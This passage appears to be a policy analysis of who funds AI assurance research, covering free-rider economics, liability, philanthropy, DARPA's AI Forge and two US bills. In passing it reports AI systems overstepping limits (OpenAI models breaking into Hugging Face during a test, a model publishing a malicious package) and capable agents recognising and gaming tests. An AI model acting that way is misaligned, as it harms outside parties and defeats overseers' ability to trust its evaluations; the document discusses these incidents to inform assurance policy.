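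The largest difference between auditing in Gujarat and auditing AI is in the backchecks. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same type of instrument, and if its result differed greatly from the auditor's, the auditor had probably cheated or made a mistake. Backchecks also deter cheating at a reasonable cost. If a clearinghouse repeated one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated.

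Two honest teams auditing the same AI system may well disagree. The Evaluation Cards data showed that organisations already publish conflicting scores for the same model and benchmark, and an auditor's verdict involves more judgement than a score. If honest auditors often disagree, a clearinghouse cannot treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty and has no standard for awarding a bonus for accuracy. Repeating an investigation as expensive as METR's would also use up the fund quickly.

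Some claims about AI are already precise enough for a backcheck. A second team could test whether a model in training can reach the internet, whether monitoring software covered all the records it was supposed to, or whether OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A clearinghouse could begin with audits of such claims. If a developer claims that a model will not deceive its users, or that a triage tool is safe enough for a new hospital, the clearinghouse could stop the developer from choosing a friendly assessor, but even an independent assessor would lack a reliable way to tell whether the claim is true.

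## Why might companies underinvest in assurance research?

Independent assessors need reliable methods, and somebody has to pay to develop them. AI developers have the money, models and engineers to do this, and they would profit if customers trusted their products more. But campaigners for public funding argue that developers may still underinvest, because a company that pays for a good test method bears the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit.

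The argument that companies underinvest starts from the economic idea of a public good, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from those who did not pay. A published method for detecting whether a model has seen test questions in advance is an example. One laboratory's use of it doesn't stop others from using it, and anyone can copy it from the paper. Not all assurance work is a public good. A vendor's tests of its own triage tool mainly benefit the vendor, and a testing firm can keep its software secret and charge for it. But outsiders can't check a test they can't see, and scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same test.

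### Six developers and one test method

Suppose a test method costs 60 to develop and would save each of six developers 15 in failures and wasted work. Together they would save 90, which is 30 more than the method costs. But a single developer would spend 60 to save 15, so none would build it alone.

If all six developers split the cost of 60 equally, each would pay 10 for a benefit of 15, a net gain of 5. But a developer that let the other five pay 12 each would gain the full 15, while the others would gain only 3 each. Each developer therefore has an incentive to hold out, but if two did, the remaining four would have to pay 15 each and would gain nothing.

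Six companies might eventually reach a deal, but larger groups find it harder. If the same total benefit of 90 were spread over 600 hospitals, each would gain 0.15, and more than 400 would have to contribute before the contributors gained more than they paid.

Several changes could get the method built.

| Change | How it alters the sums | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Each developer signs a contract to pay 10, which takes effect only if all six sign. Refusing now means no method, so each signs and gains 5 | One developer refuses anyway, betting that the other five will go ahead at 12 each |
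| Subsidy | The government pays 46. One developer can then build the method for 14 and gain 1 | Taxpayers may pay for something the developers would have agreed to build |
| Mandate | A law makes each developer pay 10 towards the method | Officials may choose the wrong method |
| Liability | Each developer's failures also cost outsiders 50, which the method would prevent. If the developer has to compensate them, the method is worth 65 to it, enough to build it alone | If victims recover only half their losses, the method is worth 40, and nobody builds it alone |

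These changes can work together. If the government paid 20 towards a consortium, three developers could cover the other 40 and still gain, so the project could go ahead even if three others refused. If a mandate required developers to run a test but didn't specify which one, they might pool their money for the good method, or they might look for the cheapest test that satisfies the law. Even under full liability, each developer would prefer to wait for another to build and publish the method.

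The example also assumes that everyone knows what the method will be worth, which is rarely true of research. If each developer would gain only 5, the method would be worth 30 to them in total, and a subsidy would fund a method that cost twice that. No developer would build it alone in either case, so their refusal does not show that a project deserves public money.

### Harm to outsiders and uninformed buyers

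AI failures often hurt people who had no part in building or buying the system. A test led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, which was not involved in the test, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that fifteen outside systems installed. Economists call such harm an external cost. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing this harm, even with no rivals to free-ride on.

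Nobody has a good estimate of the total. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026), an opinion article in Newsweek, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But more people using AI, or more people reporting its failures, would raise the count even if each system became safer. The count also doesn't show how many of the incidents better assurance would have prevented.

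Buyers who could recognise good assurance work could push developers to invest in it. Suppose a hospital would pay 10 for an audit that reliably finds faults and 2 for a superficial one. The reliable audit costs 8 to carry out and the superficial one costs 1. The hospital can't tell them apart and believes that half the audits on sale are superficial, so it offers the average value, 6. Careful auditors can't cover their costs at that price and leave the market. The hospital then realises that only superficial audits remain and offers 2. Nobody sells reliable audits any more, even though they are worth more to the hospital than they cost to carry out, and nobody has a commercial reason to fund research that would improve them.

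The British market shows signs of this problem. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), researchers surveyed 1,347 business leaders, interviewed 30 and held focus groups with 35 members of the public. Of the business leaders surveyed, 94% had heard of performance testing, but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Focus group participants looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark. The department concluded that consumers' purchases do not give businesses a clear signal about which risks matter. The survey did not, however, measure the quality of the assurance that respondents bought.

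### What advocates argue and what they would gain

*Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls assurance science "a collective good, one that the market will not provide" at the necessary pace. It attributes this to competition and the difficulty of the work. Market pressure, personal rivalries between executives, uncertain returns and geopolitics all push companies to spend on more capable models. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders similarly told Axios that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

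The group's second point is that the research is exceptionally hard. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, still explains only parts of the model's behaviour. But difficulty alone is a weak reason for public funding, because drug companies pay for difficult research when a patent lets them keep the profits. An AI developer has less reason to spend years on a general test method if its rivals can copy it.

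Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, makes a narrower claim. He accepts that companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service or a driverless car that crashes. He expects them to neglect three other areas:

- basic research into unexpected abilities and behaviour, which is expensive and brings little immediate revenue;
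- protection of AI infrastructure against attacks by states, which may take years and require companies to coordinate;
- failures that emerge when many AI agents interact, where it is unclear who is liable.

This version of the argument is easier to defend because it specifies which research the market would neglect and why. However, which research the market neglects can change over time. Kraprayoon wrote it a year before the Hugging Face incident, which made unexpected behaviour by agents a costly and public problem for a leading developer.

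Companies may have little commercial reason to fund assurance for defence and intelligence uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that intelligence agencies are deploying AI where failures are unlikely to face public scrutiny, so the developer's reputation may not suffer. Few commercial customers need software that survives an attack by a foreign army. But a defence ministry can pay for the assurance it needs, as it pays for aircraft that no airline would buy. The market-failure argument is stronger for methods that civilians could also use, because one ministry's budget would not reflect their value to everyone who could use them.

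The British government argues for AI assurance on the grounds of growth, expecting it to persuade more organisations to adopt AI and to become an industry in its own right, like cybersecurity, which the government values at nearly £4 billion a year. In November 2024 the government forecast that Britain's AI assurance market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035 if the market kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later, the government's roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion, based on more optimistic assumptions. These forecasts are a poor guide to how much to spend, because changing the assumptions almost tripled the figure.

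*Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, cites an even larger figure. In a model by the investment firm Juniper Ventures, worldwide sales of AI assurance technology grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, more than doubling each year on average. If Britain won the same share of this market as it has of the cybersecurity market, about 8.5%, its companies would earn almost $24 billion a year.

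Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that private investors hesitate, despite the potential size of the assurance market, because they don't know what regulation will require, which products customers will want or when demand will arrive. Clear rules might remove much of that uncertainty without a subsidy, but they recommend both mandatory standards and £60 million in grants and prizes.

Weak assurance hasn't stopped companies from buying AI either. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing. Better assurance may still matter for adoption in hospitals and other settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

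Most of those who ask for funding would benefit from it. MITRE's federally funded research centres and its assurance laboratory could do some of the work. Kraprayoon wrote for both the Federation of American Scientists and the Social Market Foundation. In 2024 he and his co-author worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank whose subject would become more important. Americans for Responsible Innovation would gain influence if Congress adopted its proposals. British ministers want jobs and growth to show voters, and Juniper Ventures has an interest in attracting other investors to the field.

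AI developers would gain too. They make up 225 of the 524 British firms that the department counted as suppliers of AI assurance, so public support for the industry could easily reach companies that assess their own products. These interests matter most when an argument depends on a market forecast, because readers have to take much of a growth model on trust, whereas they can check the arithmetic of free riding themselves.

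### Reasons for companies to pay

Companies already spend on safety when failures threaten their business. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). No law set that figure, but OpenAI had been publicly embarrassed and had strong reasons to avoid a repeat. However, it had not monitored the relevant tests before the break-in, so this is better evidence that companies respond to failures than that they prevent them.

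The British department found that most users of assurance seek it to protect their reputations. Outside groups can strengthen that incentive by publicly comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic for its detailed safety framework and told it to restore its earlier commitments to pause development. Such criticism can embarrass a company but can't force it to change.

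Anthropic's reason for the retreat supports the view that competition weakens safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a passage on what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures while others moved ahead, and Anthropic has said it will not slow down alone. Still, pausing sets a company back far more than developing a test method does, so a developer that refuses to fall months behind its rivals might willingly share the cost of a better benchmark.

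*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) explores how an AI developer might do more safety research without falling behind. In its economic model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, safety research and work on new capabilities. Moving compute from customers to safety does not change when new capabilities arrive. Doing this early lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

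These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, so they can't show that the research works. They suggest that a company could sacrifice some customer service instead of its place in the race. But customers might move to a competitor, and in Gan's model a regulator sets the limits.

Liability should work best for harm that a court can trace and a company can pay for. It gives weaker protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Victims may also be unable to prove which of several interacting agents caused their loss.

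Insurance could solve part of the free-rider problem. If one insurer covered all six developers in the example and the method cut claims by 15 per developer, the insurer would save 90 and could pay the 60 itself. If six insurers covered one developer each, each would save only 15, so they would face the same problem as the developers. Insurers also need records of past losses to set premiums and decide which tests justify a discount, but few records link assurance test results to later harm.

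Developers are also in the best position to do the research. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The British department notes that outside suppliers need access to information about how developers build models, and Kraprayoon acknowledges that much of the expertise is in universities, startups and leading AI companies. A government can fund a university team, but the team may have to study an older or smaller model if no developer gives it access to the latest one. These are strong reasons to involve developers in the research, but developers still have an incentive to neglect work that mainly benefits others.

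Anthropic has a further reason to weigh those benefits. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company decides how much assurance research that balance requires.

### Risks of public funding

Public money can displace private money. If five of the six developers were about to pay 12 each for a method and the government offered the full 60, they would accept, and taxpayers would fund work that the companies would have funded anyway. Partial displacement is more likely. If a $100 million programme led companies to cut their own spending by $70 million, it would add only $30 million of research. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites US medical research as a case in which government funding did not crowd out private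 investment, but AI companies may respond differently from drug companies.

Funders can reduce the risk by choosing work that companies are unlikely to do, such as research on failures with no clear owner. They can also ask companies to match their funding, although a company can do this by counting a project it had already planned.

Large developers could also influence how the money is spent. Under Kraprayoon's proposed research consortium, companies would contribute model access and computing credits. In return, they would get early access to results, help from government-funded researchers on their own deployment problems, and full rights to commercialize the inventions. These terms might be necessary to get companies to take part, but they also give companies a say in which problems researchers study. A developer would rather help with a test its model passes than one that might delay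 a launch. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways also acknowledge that startups may lose prizes to large firms, since whoever solves the problem first gets paid.

A different objection is that immature assurance can make people less safe. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous systems, and hospitals buy only systems that pass. If they use AI as much as before, the test halves the harm. But if the test reassures them and they use AI twice as often, the harm returns to its original level, although patients may get more benefit from the safe systems. If they use it three times as often, the harm is 50% higher than it was without the test.

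This danger is a good reason not to sell weak certificates. It counts less against research, because it takes research to find out that a test misses half the dangerous systems. Funders could do harm by rewarding firms for the number of certificates they issue, as an industrial policy aimed at market growth might.

### Will AI do the research?

Governments might also be wise to wait if AI will soon make assurance research cheap. In the six-developer example, if automation cut the cost of the method from 60 to 12, any developer could build it alone and gain 3, so the free-rider problem would no longer stop developers from building it.

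Claude "leads" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from high-level instructions while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. It used Claude both to investigate how staff did the tasks and to grade how automated they were, so errors in Claude's judgement could affect the result.

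*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI agents on safety research. The agents had to devise extra training to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users). Their best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

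Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop a one-shot method for the same problems, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. Researchers with months to refine their methods might do better, but an agent that beats a day's work by an expert is already useful and can run in many copies.

The agents in the experiment relied on public benchmarks to measure their progress. Before they could reduce deception, somebody had to decide what counts as deception and how to measure it. Assurance methods are weakest at this step, and a fast optimiser working towards a poor benchmark could produce a model that scores well and still deceives people. Cheap research on known failures therefore makes good shared measures more valuable.

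The experiment also gave the agents their problems, so it did not test whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes what could go wrong if people relied on AI for the whole process. Some alignment tasks have no clear test of success and are hard for people to supervise. AI systems doing this work could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Everyone would then be confident in a safety assessment that was wrong. The paper argues that this could happen even if the AI systems were not trying to deceive anyone. Its argument is theoretical, and it does not measure how often such errors occur.

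A bad method for checking safety can produce reassuring results for years, whereas developers can tell that a method for making a model faster has failed when the model runs slowly. Automation is therefore a good reason to stop paying people for research that can be graded with a benchmark, but people would still have to build the benchmarks, collect evidence from real use and check the conclusions of the AI systems doing the research.

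### What is known about spending

No public figure shows how much companies spend on assurance research. The closest is Anthropic's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026.

Even this figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share of compute may understate the effort. Safety work also includes research on making models behave better, which is distinct from research on how to check them. Measuring the share by headcount would give a different figure. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but called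 the estimate rough.

Companies could also raise their reported share of assurance research by relabelling other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for sorting a developer's computing work, but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort each activity by whether it really improves capabilities. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more profitable.

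*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) calls for independent auditors to verify companies' regular disclosures of how they use their compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Until other developers publish comparable numbers, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

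Philanthropic giving is easier to track. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates, in millions of dollars, how much the main donors give to AI safety as a whole.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Four smaller funders | 16 | 50 |
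| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

Adding two more funds, with about $13 million between them, would hardly change the totals. The bulletin calls many of its numbers "best guesses". The totals may count some money twice, because one funder gives to another, and the forecast for Longview is simply double the amount Longview moved in the first half of 2026. But the growth is too large for these errors to explain. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $40 million for 2019, though that counted only one group of donors.

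The donors' wealth depends partly on the industry they are trying to make safer. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major donors are heavily invested in AI too. If AI companies lost most of their value, philanthropic funding could shrink just as the companies cut their own research. Government money would be less exposed, though a fall in AI shares that hurt the wider economy would reduce tax revenue.

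Government spending is the hardest to add up. Individual programmes have published budgets, such as the £59 million that Britain's research agency ARIA committed to research on mathematical safety guarantees for AI and the £11 million that the British government promised for an assurance innovation fund. But such budgets can cover several years, and they mix research on assurance with research on making AI itself safer, so adding them up would not show how much governments spend on assurance each year.

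Economists cannot estimate from the available numbers how far spending falls short of what would be worthwhile. They would need to know how much companies spend on methods that others can use, and how much harm another million dollars of such research would prevent.

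## What has been funded and proposed, and how would each scheme work?

A figure for research funding can refer to money at different stages. In the United States, Congress may pass a law authorising an agency to run a programme and capping its funding. Congress then has to appropriate the money in a second law. The agency awards it to researchers, who spend it over months or years. Anyone can propose a sum before this process starts, and one think-tank report has proposed spending $1.5 billion on safer AI. AI Forge, a US government programme that has already invited applications, offers to fund university projects of about $750,000 to $3 million.

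### How AI Forge began

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which called for a programme to advance research in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control researchers look for ways to keep AI systems within limits that people set. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, was to lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI and the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

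In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting guide for researchers, lists 15 challenges, five in each of three areas. DARPA published the guide on 1 June with a launch announcement (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026) and plans to revise the list every six months.

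DARPA justifies the programme with a version of the market-failure argument. It says companies neglect these problems, which matter for national security, because they have no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's manager, Matthew Marge, told a conference in August that "the market will not solve this organically". His slides, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), contrast companies, which have enormous computing power but a narrow focus, with universities, which study a wide range of questions with little computing power. AI Forge is for research that needs both breadth and computing power.

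Because the companies help choose the problems, the research is more likely to fit real systems. But researchers may use the resulting methods to judge the same companies' models. DARPA even tells companies on its *AI Forge* programme page that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI.

### What the assurance challenges ask for

DARPA wrote in its guide that it wanted to build "a robust ecosystem for AI assurance", but assurance was not one of the three original areas. The last challenge in each area was about evaluation.

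AI systems that do scientific research can be hard to grade once their knowledge exceeds that of experts. Suppose an AI system proposes a new catalyst and gives a long explanation of why it should work. Chemists can test the catalyst, which may take months, but few may be able to judge the explanation. DARPA wants methods that combine uncertain judgements from people and AI graders, as well as ways to test the graders. Testing is important because several graders that make the same mistakes are no better than one.

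The last item on the control list was predictive evaluation. According to DARPA, results from current benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance", and capable agents can recognise a test and game it. Testers would intervene as an agent worked, for example by cutting off a data source halfway through a mission, instead of watching it complete a fixed set of tasks. They would also vary the tasks so that models could not memorise them, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. The results would become part of an assurance case, together with evidence from monitoring and containment.

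Interventions can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a drone's position sensor fails on one flight in 10,000, and engineers want to show that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a crash caused by that failure. By the 3/p rule, they would need about three million ordinary flights without such a crash. If they deliberately switched the sensor off, 300 flights without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, that the drone crashes in fewer than one in 100 of these failures, which amounts to fewer than one flight in a million. This method requires knowing how often the sensor fails, and the staged failure must resemble a real one. It also covers only causes that somebody has thought of, so it would not have found the unusual chain of events in Anthropic's hacking exercises unless a tester had imagined something like it.

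For adversarial robustness, DARPA asked for a common classification of attacks, uniform metrics, and tests that turn red teams' findings into evaluations others can repeat. The results should be credible enough for officials who certify systems. But a robustness score means little without a description of the attacker. A system might withstand ten attempts by a person but fail against ten thousand by another AI system that learns from each refusal.

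For the second cycle, DARPA reorganised the list and made AI assurance a fourth area. The programme's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, shows nine challenges, two of them under assurance. Researchers are to find ways to:

- verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which continues the earlier challenge;
- "maintain defensible mission assurance over time", which means justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

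The second of these addresses the question of how much of the evidence still counts after a software update, which MITRE and the defence department had left open. A general method for deciding this would be valuable well beyond defence.

Three of the 15 original challenges were about evaluation, and two of the nine new ones are about assurance. That is about a fifth of each set, so the new area is a smaller change than it looks. Judging by the titles, benchmarking for adversarial robustness no longer has its own challenge.

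### How an AI Forge project would work

Riverside Research, a non-profit, administers the competition. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, describes the steps in *About AI Forge*. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A governing council led by DARPA and NSF picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Each winning team has 12 months, after which it must demonstrate its results to the council. DARPA expects to open a new cycle about every six months.

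Only US universities and military academies can apply. National laboratories and federally funded research centres, including the six that MITRE runs, cannot take part even as partners. This limits MITRE's ability to benefit from at least one programme of the kind it has called for, but it also excludes some of the people with the most practical experience of AI assurance.

DARPA's request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher" per project, with several awards a year. DARPA capped project budgets at $1.5 million in the first cycle, including salaries and overheads. It published no total in the request or the launch announcement. Six awards a year would cost $9 million at the first-cycle cap and $18 million at $3 million each.

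Computing costs do not count towards the cap. In Marge's plan, the government provides management and basic funding, the AI companies provide computing power and credits for using their models, and the security agencies provide data and examples of how they would use AI. In return, the companies get early access to software, a share in the intellectual property and contact with potential recruits. The credits could be worth a lot to a university, since METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, which would be more than a quarter of a $1.5 million budget.

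Apart from the computing, the AI Forge awards are ordinary in size. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026), the defence department awarded $150 million in October 2026 to 20 university teams for basic research on other subjects, an average of $7.5 million each over five years. That is $1.5 million a year per team, the same as the AI Forge cap, but for five times as long.

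One year is enough to build a tool and show that it works on a few models, but it is short for finding out whether the tool's predictions come true. A team that spends eight months developing a test has four months left to compare the test's predictions with what systems do in use. The new challenge on assurance over time is a particularly poor fit for a one-year term, because a team would have to follow a system through several updates. The team could apply again in a later cycle, but it would have to compete again, and its researchers might have taken other jobs by then.

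Access is another limit. Model credits let researchers query a model as a customer could, but they do not include records of real conversations, which OpenAI relied on to forecast its own model's behaviour. The security agencies' data could fill part of this gap, but only for the agencies' own uses. A university that wanted to forecast how a model behaves with hospital patients would still need a developer or a hospital to cooperate.

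AI Forge's approach to ownership fits the public-good problem well, because teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anybody use, change and sell the software. DARPA told universities unwilling to share intellectual property not to respond. In Kraprayoon's proposed consortium, by contrast, companies would get full rights to commercialise inventions. Open release creates a problem for test methods, because developers can train their models on published questions. A team could avoid this by publishing the software that generates the questions and keeping each new set secret until after the test.

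DARPA says it will measure success partly by whether the programme creates a durable partnership with shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks, but it gives no numerical target. A partnership could last for years and still produce tests that predict little. A better measure would be how well the new tests predict failures in systems that the people who designed the tests had never seen.

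It is too early to apply any such measure. In August, GovSignals' *AI Forge* listed 129 universities and 13 government sponsors, but no companies, active projects or published outcomes. The first cycle had already closed to applicants by then. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December, so the programme has shown little beyond universities' interest.

### Two bills in Congress

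Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on 27 April 2026. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $10 million for its work in the 2027 fiscal year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House referred the bill to seven committees. It does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

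The $10 million that the bill would authorise for CAISI would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first-cycle cap, or for the tokens in 25 investigations like METR's. The bill's provisions on CAISI would last six years, but it would authorise money for only one of those years. CAISI can also draw on other NIST funds and staff, and the bill would encourage it to use computing resources from companies, universities and federal laboratories.

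CAISI would use the money to evaluate AI systems and improve measurement methods. NIST would also set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups to tell CAISI what its members need and where its research has gaps. NIST already has an AI consortium, whose members took part in its workshops on monitoring, so the bill would mainly give such an arrangement a legal basis and require it to report to Congress.

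Companies would not have to give CAISI any data, and no public agency could regulate them using information they chose to share. These terms should make companies more willing to describe their failures, but would also let them withhold the records that researchers most need. The results would mostly be voluntary guidance that anyone could use. NIST's director would choose the measures of success and report them to Congress each year.

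Less prominent parts of the bill concern MITRE's complaint that no standard matches the amount of assurance to what is at stake. CAISI could develop reference examples of AI uses, with criteria for judging the safety risk in each. NIST would write guidance on how to set reasonable risk tolerances for different uses. The guidance is one of the few proposals that deal directly with MITRE's complaint, but it has no budget of its own, while the bill sets aside $5 million over five years to help organisations host meetings about technical standards in the United States.

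The other bill, S. 3336, would pay for results once they are achieved. Under the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Homeland Security would hold prize competitions to advance interpretability and adversarial robustness. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025, and the Senate referred it to its homeland security committee. It also appears not to have become law and faces the same January deadline.

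With a prize, the government pays only if a team succeeds, and it does not have to guess in advance which one will. Competitors cover their own costs until then. If ten equally good teams compete for $1 million, each has a one in ten chance of winning and should be willing to spend up to $100,000. Large companies can afford to lose that sum, but a small university group may not be able to, and it would also have to find the computing power.

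A prize also needs a fair way to choose the winner, which is hard in a field that lacks good measures. A competition for the highest score on a robustness test would reward teams that exploit weaknesses in the test. The organisers could avoid this by planting hidden faults in a set of models and counting how many each team finds. They would then know the right answers, which is rare in AI assurance. A team that found 45 of 50 planted faults would have a known success rate, though perhaps only for the kinds of fault that organisers know how to plant.

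### British funds and private donors

The British government works through several bodies. Staff at its AI Security Institute develop and publish methods such as HiBayES. ARIA's £59 million for mathematical safety guarantees is mainly for building safer systems. Ministers described only the £11 million innovation fund, promised in September 2025, as money specifically for assurance.

Private donors are expected to give about $1.78 billion to AI safety in 2026. Even 1% of that would be well above the sum H.R. 8516 would authorise for CAISI. Nobody publishes how much of donors' AI safety giving goes to assurance. Donors can decide quickly, fund work in any country and support projects with no link to national security. But they can't require a developer to open its records, and a test method they fund gains no official standing unless a standards body or regulator adopts it.

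The table compares the schemes for which the terms are clearest.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who does the work | Who can use the results | What counts as success | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | US government; companies add computing and model credits | Universities | Anyone, under open licences | Shared tools, standards and benchmarks; a lasting partnership | First cycle closed; second announced |
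| CAISI under H.R. 8516 | US government | NIST staff, with advice from a consortium | Anyone, as voluntary guidance | Goals set by NIST's director | Introduced April 2026 |
| Prizes under S. 3336 | US government pays winners; entrants pay their own costs first | Anyone who meets the entry rules | Depends on the rules | Winning the competition | Introduced December 2025 |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Mostly non-profits and universities | Depends on the grant | The donor's own judgement | Grants already being paid |

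### Proposals without money behind them

MITRE has proposed a national network of AI assurance laboratories, but the proposal has no budget. According to MITRE's summary of the paper by Robbins and colleagues, each laboratory would specialise in one sector and be supported by public-private partnerships. Robbins and colleagues argue that AI is a collection of very different methods and draws on many disciplines, from neuroscience to linguistics.

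A health laboratory could take over work that individual hospitals struggle to afford. It might keep a mock ward where vendors have to test their robots with the lights off, collect reference measurements from many hospitals, and train assessors on real systems. But its founders would have to decide who pays for it after the first few years. If vendors paid for each test, the laboratory would have the same reason to please them as any other auditor. If hospitals paid by subscription, some would wait for others to fund the work and then read the results.

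NSF has funded something similar through AI test beds in areas including wireless communications, transport, disaster planning and precision agriculture. One, led by Rutgers University, builds on an existing city-scale project to try out AI in wireless networks. Because these test beds give researchers realistic conditions, they could help narrow the gap between how systems perform in tests and in use. However, their stated purpose is to improve AI applications and speed up their deployment, while an assurance laboratory would also have to tell outsiders when a system fails.

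*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) proposes spending about $1.5 billion over five years, starting with $200 million in the first year and rising annually. Carchidi wrote the report for the New Lines Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington. A White House office would coordinate the spending across federal agencies, and any private contributions would be additional. NSF would also set up a research institute with $80 million to $100 million over five years, four to five times what such institutes usually receive.

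Carchidi wants to fund mostly neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic, rather than assurance. The funding would be for uses where a failure can injure people, because he doubts that neural networks alone will become reliable enough. The assurance part consists of two working groups at CAISI. One would spend three to six months drawing up a research agenda for measuring neuro-symbolic systems. The other would consider whether civilian AI needs a scale of "autonomy readiness", modelled on the nine levels that the defence department uses to describe how mature a technology is. Those levels range from ideas that researchers have only begun to study to systems that work in real operations.

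Explicit rules would make part of a system easier to verify, but like a guard that relies on learned perception, they can fail when the perception is wrong. A rule for braking does not help if the neural network misses the pedestrian. Carchidi acknowledges that an error-prone learned component threatens the whole system, and that isolating it until its errors don't matter also gives up most of its benefits. He calls for research into better combinations of the two, and does not claim that they exist yet.

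He also replies to the objection that neuro-symbolic AI is too unproven to deserve so much money. Neural networks were a long shot too in the 1980s, when NSF supported John Hopfield, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on them. But we can't infer from one success how often long shots succeed, since the failures are mostly forgotten. His better argument is that funding an alternative is a hedge. Companies already spend far more than $1.5 billion on neural networks, so public money for an alternative would hardly slow them down, and the alternative would be useful if their approach reached a limit. That is an argument for diversity in AI research, and it would be equally strong if assurance methods were mature.

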